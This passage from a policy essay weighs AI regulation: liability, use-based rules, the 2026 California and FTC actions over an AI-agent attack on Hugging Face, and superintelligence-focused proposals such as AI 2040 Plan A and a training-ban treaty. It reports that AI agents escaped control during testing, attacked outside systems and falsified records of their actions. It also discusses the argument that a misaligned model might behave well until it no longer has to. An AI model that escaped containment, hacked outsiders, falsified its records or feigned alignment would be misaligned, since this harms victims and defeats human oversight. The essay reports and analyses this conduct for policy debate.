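Even a large marginal risk wouldn't justify a rule that can't work. Koonin (2026), a former under secretary at the Department of Energy, accepts in the Hoover Institution working paper *Regulating AI Development* that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders. But Koonin doubts that they can control the development of more capable systems around the world, and gives three reasons.

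An international agreement to stop AI development would be hard to verify. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and for large plants that show up in satellite images, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. Countries also tend to abandon agreements that become expensive, as many have with promises to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and AI offers military as well as economic advantages. Authoritarian governments could cheat while democracies complied openly. Finally, giving up AI development means giving up better medicine and higher productivity, which voters are unlikely to tolerate for long.

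Koonin overstates the first point when he writes that a credit card and a cloud account are enough. They are enough to run or adapt an existing model, but not to get the huge number of chips needed to train a frontier model. His argument is stronger for models that are already public.

Koonin's argument is also mostly about global control, which many domestic rules don't need. OpenAI and Anthropic developed the models behind the recorded incidents of 2026, and a rule on how American companies contain their agents would be worth having even if China didn't copy it. Koonin supports a fairly demanding domestic system. He would require frontier developers to document their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents. A government body would have confidential access to these records and the power to require changes. He rejects approval before release, partly because a single test can't anticipate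 all the ways people will use a model. He also warns that a company might move abroad to escape supervision, though it would still have to obey American law to sell to Americans.

Falling costs also make it harder for a regulator to control a dangerous ability. Suppose training a model with that ability costs $1 billion today, and the cost falls by a factor of ten every year. After three years it would be $1 million. A regulator that began by supervising five companies would then have to watch thousands of businesses and universities in many countries, including some that didn't need specialised chips. Because AI has no sharp boundary with other software, the regulator's powers might also have to keep expanding until they covered much of computing.

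The regulator could keep the number of developers it supervises from growing by covering only the most capable models at any time and dropping older ones as the frontier advances. That works as long as the rules don't slow the frontier much. If they do, more developers catch up with it, and the number to supervise grows again. The argument is therefore strong against a long pause or a permanent licensing system for a fixed level of ability, but weak against a duty to report incidents, which a few leading companies could carry out without anyone supervising the rest. It also implies that frontier rules can't keep an ability rare, and that defenders will eventually have to cope with everyone having it.

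### Planning for systems that differ in kind

Ball, by contrast, expects AI to change the world. He told Wiblin in September 2025 that he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%. He is still sceptical about regulation, which shows that someone can accept dramatic forecasts about AI and conclude that most new rules should wait.

His essay in Hyperdimensional distinguishes "really good" language models from future systems of a different kind. The future systems could pursue goals over long periods and learn from experience as people do, whereas current models only keep notes. He guessed in 2025 that developers would first build them between 2029 and 2035. They might require society to rethink nearly all its institutions, but he would not recommend costly policies for them yet, because nobody knows what they will be like.

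He is especially worried about path dependence, where early choices restrict later ones. A law written for one kind of AI creates officials, compliance departments and habits that outlast it. He thinks SB 1047 would have written into law compute thresholds that were already out of date by the time Newsom vetoed the bill. A bad early law might also suppress open-weight models, which he thinks could prevent a few AI companies from becoming too powerful.

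Ball's change of position shows that someone can be cautious about new rules without asking for evidence indefinitely. He opposed SB 1047 because models at the time were bad at reflecting on their work and correcting mistakes, and he publicly promised to reconsider if that improved. Within months, OpenAI's o1 was better at both, and a year later he supported SB 53.

However, the two kinds of system may not arrive separately. By the summer of 2026, agents could coordinate an attack over several days, which is some way towards the first of his two abilities, though they still fell well short of the second. A reader of his essay pointed out that inaction also creates path dependence. While legislators wait, companies get richer and politics gets more polarised, so by the time legislators have designed a sensible law, they may no longer be able to pass it.

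Ball accepts that ordinary law has limits. He told Wiblin that markets, insurance and liability may not deal efficiently with very unlikely catastrophes, and that governments are best placed to handle such risks.

### What liability leaves out

Liability can fail to deter a company that could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a developer is worth $1 billion, and each year there is a 1% chance that its model will cause a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is $100 million a year. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. A precaution that costs $30 million a year and removes the risk would leave society $70 million better off and the company $20 million worse off. A company that cares only about profit will skip the precaution, even if a court would certainly hold it responsible. If the accident happens, the victims bear the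 remaining $9 billion.

Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that had to pay the full $10 billion would insist on the precaution. But the insurer would have to estimate the 1% and have enough money to pay. The example fits small developers better than OpenAI or Anthropic, which are worth far more than $1 billion. This is slightly awkward for supporters of frontier bills that exempt small companies. For the largest companies, the problem arises mainly with epidemics or attacks on infrastructure, where the loss could exceed what any company could pay.

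Liability has an effect before anyone is hurt, since a company that expects to be sued will usually take more care. But money can't undo some harms, and a lawsuit requires a victim who knows what happened. Hugging Face noticed that someone was attacking it, but Anthropic took seven months to find its January incident, and the organisations affected could hardly have sued before then.

Use-based rules have a different weakness because they put the whole duty on the party that can do least about problems with the model. A hospital that buys access to a model can check how its staff use it, but it can't inspect the training or correct a tendency to hack. The developer can retrain the model, and Kapoor and colleagues note that the developer of a closed model can also restrict or block access when someone misuses it. Rules on use matter more for open-weight models, since their developers give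 up that control.

Rules on how AI is used do not always burden fewer people than rules on the technology itself. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation argues in his "Ninety-five theses" on AI that regulating by use or risk often covers far more activity than regulating a particular technology, even though it sounds friendlier to markets. He gives the EU's AI Act as an example. As a temporary measure, he would use compute thresholds to select a few leading developers for safety tests and disclosure. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*, arguing that a regulator of use has to check on everyone, while a laboratory can handle a rule on the technology by itself.

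Suppose 100,000 businesses each spend $5,000 a year to document how they use AI, for a total of $500 million. If five developers each spent $20 million on tests, the total would be $100 million. These figures are invented, and the comparison is unfair to Perault, who mainly wants prosecutors to enforce existing law after someone breaks it. That approach requires no paperwork from honest users. Hammond's point is much stronger against use-based rules that make every business assess its risks in advance.

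*I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One* also answers part of the worry about startups. It endorses Hammond's claim that testing is no real barrier to a company that can spend $100 million on a training run. Hammond calls these developers "AGI labs", but the argument doesn't depend on their building AGI. Mowshowitz thinks the government would benefit from seeing what they are doing even if AGI is not near.

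### Existing law in 2026

Two cases in late 2026 tested whether existing law is adequate, and neither had produced a result by early December. In one, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Bonta dismissed stories of rogue AI as science fiction and blamed the company's culture, so his case doesn't depend on AGI.

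International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims by the state. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about safety and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and said it has strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

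The amount of money at stake could range from trivial to serious. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. A court might count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter most.

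If California wins such an order, Perault and Casado will have a good example of general law covering a new kind of harm. But a judge would then be setting testing standards for one company, months or years after the attack, while its competitors waited to see whether the same standards applied to them. If California loses because nuisance law doesn't cover the case, legislators will have found a gap that hacking laws may not fill, since those laws generally punish deliberate break-ins and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack.

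The other test is an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that in October the agency subpoenaed both companies for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, and has used this power against companies that failed to protect customers' data. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in hacking tests harm outsiders, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

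That would cover the July attack well, but it was a suggestion, not a ruling. Relying only on the FTC's power over deception also favors companies that stay silent about safety, because a company that promises nothing is harder to accuse of deception than one that publishes detailed promises. A law that requires every large developer to publish a safety framework, as SB 53 does, removes much of that advantage.

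Existing law has at least let officials demand answers, though they did so after OpenAI had disclosed the attack and reporters had covered it for months. California learned of the 80 cases from the company, and a prosecutor who doesn't know that an incident happened has no reason to send a subpoena. The argument for a new reporting duty therefore holds even if California and the FTC both succeed. Koonin and Ball, who doubt most new regulation, already support rules of roughly this kind. The argument for requiring approval before release depends more on how the two cases turn out. If courts can make developers pay for careless tests quickly enough to change how later tests are run, there is less need for a regulator to approve each model, at least for harms that a company can afford to repair.

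## Objections from people who expect superintelligence

People who expect superintelligence accept most of the rules that present harms can justify, but consider them far too weak. For example, a court can hold a careless company liable only if someone is left to sue it, and they think the worst accident would leave no one able to sue. They also worry that such an accident will come with little warning, and that advocates who keep quiet about it are misleading the public.

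### Waiting for an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the best-known argument against waiting for clear signs of danger. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

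Yudkowsky thinks people are more afraid of looking foolish than of wasting effort. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has too, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argues that AGI will never have an alarm like this because every sign of it will be open to dispute. Even experts may not see AGI coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

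Events since 2017 have borne out part of this. After the Hugging Face attack, Kahn and Forlini asked in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) whether it was the "Three Mile Island for AI" that some experts thought governments would need before they acted. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company tests models for AI developers, saw the attack as clear evidence that nobody knows how to make powerful agents fully safe, but the cybersecurity researcher Jake Williams strongly suspected an ordinary failure of controls at OpenAI. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a 2026 essay, observes that society was still mostly not waking up to the danger, though its author thought the attack might change that.

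Yudkowsky was wrong to expect the heads of major AI groups to keep writing articles against worrying about extinction until almost the end. Several of them called for a slowdown in September 2026. He also expected governments that had ignored early signs to handle later ones badly. The Trump administration took office intending to dismantle AI regulation, but as Kahn and Forlini describe, it changed course within months of seeing what Anthropic's Mythos could do. Officials didn't have to agree about AGI to act against hacking. Yudkowsky could reply that they acted on the danger they could see, and that rules written to stop hackers may do little about a superintelligence.

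### Whether harm would come first

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that there may be little harm to see. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to give everyone time to notice problems. The reply counters that the most eager adopters set the pace, and that the most important of these are AI companies. They already use their own models and face little regulation, so AI research would not slow down even if hospitals took ten years to trust AI.

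Both sides expect AI's role in research to grow gradually, but people who expect superintelligence reply that gradual growth can still be steep enough to be dangerous. METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's research had roughly doubled is consistent with such growth, though it doesn't show that the growth will keep getting steeper.

The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit that chance imposes on such tasks. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be exactly at human level. The experiments in which AI beat elite debaters suggest the project is right about persuasion in general, although changing someone's view of a policy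 is easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, gives another reason why harm might not come first. A capable model with the wrong goals might realise that its developer would correct them, and so behave well until it no longer had to. A clean safety record would therefore be weak evidence of safety. This is plausible, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had already falsified records of what they did. But if a dangerous model can also behave well, the claim needs some other kind of evidence. Researchers could, for example, deliberately train a deceptive model and test whether their methods expose it.

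Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI's goals differ disastrously from people's, a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They contrast it with nuclear war, but the AI Futures Project answers that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%.

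The AI Futures Project also recalls a column of 3 March 2020 in which the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted people who extrapolated from the growth in coronavirus cases with people who trusted that very bad scenarios rarely happen. Anyone who waited for proof that the virus would spread as easily outside China waited too long. The project concedes that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. It argues only that people who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as if they were certain of safety.

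The comparison with the pandemic in March 2020 is a good answer to anyone who would count only recorded harm. But it makes forecasts about AI seem better supported than they are, because epidemiologists had earlier pandemics to learn from and cases to count, whereas nobody has seen an intelligence explosion.

### What a delay until 2040 would require

People who believe superintelligence is dangerous propose remedies that go far beyond any bill before Congress. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

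According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country would first declare its computing infrastructure, and the world would temporarily stop training new models. After long negotiations, training would resume under "total research transparency". Companies would have to publish their algorithms and training methods, but customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should reveal "everything but the model weights" (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*).

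Neither country would have to trust the other, because each could check what the other was doing. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains how in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Only a few companies design and make advanced AI chips, so the two governments could order them to sell only to licensed customers. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, which would then go to data centres that both sides could audit. The two governments would raise the limit on AI's capabilities together and stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. AIs at that level would spend years working out how to make a superintelligence safe.

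The group calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason it doesn't propose a much longer delay. Arms control treaties also tend to collapse eventually, and if this one did, the race would resume with far more chips. Each side would therefore need a way to destroy the other's new data centres. One suggestion is for the United States to build its data centres in Mongolia, and for China to build its data centres in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war.

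The monitoring equipment would cost a few billion dollars at first, which is cheap by the industry's standards. The transparency would require a much larger sacrifice. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a METR employee, calls it "a very tall order" because the world's most powerful companies would lose most of their valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The team behind the plan estimates a 5% to 20% chance that something like it will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

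Even with the slowdown, change would be fast by ordinary standards. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the scenario, economic growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37.

MIRI researchers would go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting progress towards superintelligence until it can be made safe, potentially for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them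 in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful technology and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it doesn't exist.

### Whether present harms could justify a halt

Scher and colleagues mainly want to prevent an AI takeover, but they point out that a halt would also help with unemployment, war and misuse, so people who don't fear a takeover might support it too. A halt would be a poor way to address the harm recorded so far, however, because the treaty would let people go on using existing AI. Someone alarmed by the Hugging Face attack would have to accept all the drawbacks of a halt while models as good at hacking as OpenAI's stayed in use. A rule on how companies contain their agents would do more about that problem and have much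 smaller drawbacks.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much the case for halting AI development depends on the risk of extinction. Suppose a halt costs the world $1 trillion a year in lost medicine and productivity, and prevents $20 billion a year of fraud and hacking by models that nobody has built yet. It costs fifty times what it saves. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and that a 20-year halt would cut this to 5%. With 8 billion people alive, the halt would save 400 million lives on average, at a cost of about $50,000 each. That would be a bargain, but almost all of the benefit comes from reducing the risk of extinction. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that such probability estimates are baseless therefore has little reason left to support a halt.

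Alexander accepts something similar about Plan A. He writes that if AI only produces a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, then he is wrong about everything and "none of this really matters". A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that it would matter, because the slowdown would have delayed those inventions for no reason. Another replied that market forces could still concentrate power dangerously without superintelligence. That is a real worry, but competition law and taxes could deal with some of it without inspectors in every data centre.

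A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wrote that anyone who doesn't believe in superintelligence has "no reason for a deal with China". This is slightly too strong, since the two countries might usefully warn each other about hacking by AI agents, but the claim is right about a deal as demanding as Plan A.

Some of the steps that Kokotajlo recommends now are easier to justify. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. He recommends protection for whistleblowers, which can be justified without any belief about superintelligence. He also recommends limits on research computing, such as a rule that companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research. Hacking incidents alone would not justify that rule, because a company can run a careless test with far less than 20% of its computing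 power.

### What the public responds to

Whether advocates should lead with extinction depends partly on what persuades people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The poll used the wording of a May 2023 statement by AI scientists. When a student association put the same sentence to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed.

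Agreeing with a sentence like that takes no effort, and reading it brings the danger to mind. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) instead asked people in Britain to name, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. An estimated 9% of adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and similar weapons. People do care about extinction in general. In five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, *Beliefs about the end of humanity* found that participants wanted society to devote far more resources to preventing it.

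Caring about a danger doesn't always lead people to act on it. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they can't connect the danger to their own lives.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, published a trial in March 2026 that randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On an index of how well each subject mobilised people, environmental harm scored highest at 100, job losses scored 58, and extinction scored lowest at 14. These scores compare the messages and are not percentages of people. The trial took place before the Hugging Face attack, so extinction might score higher now.

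Legislators may respond differently from the public. ControlAI, which campaigns openly on the risk of human extinction, has persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures.

Some campaigners conclude that they should start with harms that people can see around them and act on. They argue that an organised public can protect a law from lobbyists while experts work out the details. Their best example is Britain's Online Safety Act. After a girl named Molly Russell died, her father campaigned against the harmful posts that Instagram had shown her, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The campaign helped produce a broad law, which the government later extended to AI chatbots.

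But the Online Safety Act grew within its original subject, harm to people who use online services. People who organise against a data centre because of their electricity bills may get lower bills, or get the data centre moved to another town, without affecting how any company tests its models.

### Weak rules as a step or an obstacle

The same uncertainty affects mild laws. Someone who wants a global halt can support incident reporting as a first step, because it would reveal alarming behaviour and create offices that stricter rules would need. As Platformer pointed out, no law required OpenAI to publish as much detail as it did about the Hugging Face attack. A less forthcoming company could have given the public much less cause for alarm by disclosing less.

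Mild laws could also use up support for stronger ones. Campaigners have limited time, and a legislator who has voted for one AI bill can tell constituents that the problem is solved. Psychologists have studied whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a large one. A 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues found mixed results, with some experiments finding the opposite effect.

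American experience doesn't settle the matter either. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and members of Congress proposed stricter bills in 2026, so the mild law didn't end political interest in regulation. But the hacking incidents probably did more than SB 53 to produce those bills. The type of rule may matter more than its strength. A reporting requirement keeps producing reasons to reconsider the law, whereas certifying a model as safe discourages further questions about its safety.

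### Shared reasons and hidden ones

Advocates who fear extinction but talk only about nearer harms also risk losing the public's trust. Suspicion of their motives is already common. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", and Kahn and Forlini note that many people see companies' warnings as marketing. Anthropic had been open about its fears, so candour doesn't prevent such accusations. But critics would have much better evidence of hidden motives if a campaigner had talked only about electricity bills and was then found to want a treaty with China.

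An advocate can honestly give different people different reasons for the same rule, as long as each reason is enough to justify it. The advocate is concealing something if the stated reason wouldn't justify the rule and they leave out the one that would. A listener can check by asking whether the rule would still be worth adopting if there were no danger of extinction.

Incident reporting passes this test. The AI Futures Project supports it, and so do Narayanan and Kapoor, whom the project describes as "maybe 75% allies". An advocate who fears extinction can truthfully tell a hospital manager that reporting would help the hospital learn about attacks sooner. That is reason enough for reporting, so the advocate doesn't have to begin with superintelligence, but shouldn't deny the fear if the manager asks.

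If the advocate mainly sees reporting as a step towards a ban, someone who opposes a ban would reasonably want to know that. They might still support the reporting rule, but they would check the bill more carefully for clauses that reporting can't justify, such as a power to stop all training after one serious incident.

The ban on training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations fails the test if its supporters defend it only as a response to hacking. Voters would be misled even if every claim about hacking were accurate, because hacking doesn't justify such a broad ban when less burdensome remedies exist. The deception would also make the ban fragile. If companies learned to contain their agents, the public reason for the ban would disappear, and its supporters would have to give a different one even though their private reason hadn't changed.

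By this standard the AI Futures Project has been candid. Alexander reports that it left a discussion of how to auction off galaxies out of the main text because it might put off policymakers in Washington, but published that material in an epilogue. It also openly defends the plan as a way to survive superintelligence. Kokotajlo told Axios that the group thinks "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good," even to an audience that probably won't listen.

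Trippenbach and colleagues are also open about their aims, since they list extinction among the risks at the start of their paper. A campaign that followed their advice could honestly use worries about jobs or mental health to ask for rules that those worries justify, but not to collect signatures for a halt.

### Where this leaves the two independence claims

These objections do not refute the weak independence claim. The AI Futures Project wants transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and it gives no reason to think that present harms are too small to justify them. But the claim covers only some regulation. It can't support a halt, a ban or a treaty on the scale of Plan A, so people who want those measures have to defend their forecasts in public.

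The strong claim fails because giving no weight to claims about AGI would force a government to reject Plan A however good the evidence became, even if the pace of AI research doubled every few months and developers said they had lost track of what their models were doing. Defenders of the strong claim could reply that they object only to vague talk of AGI and would consider testable forecasts, such as one that AI will do nearly all AI research by 2028. That position is sensible, but it abandons the strong claim, because such a forecast would matter mainly for what it implied about later systems.

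Neither Yudkowsky's fire alarm argument nor the coronavirus comparison shows how much weight these forecasts deserve. A government that gives them only a little weight could still fund the monitoring technology that a treaty would need. Alexander estimates that the technology would take one or two years to develop, and developing it would not commit anyone to signing.
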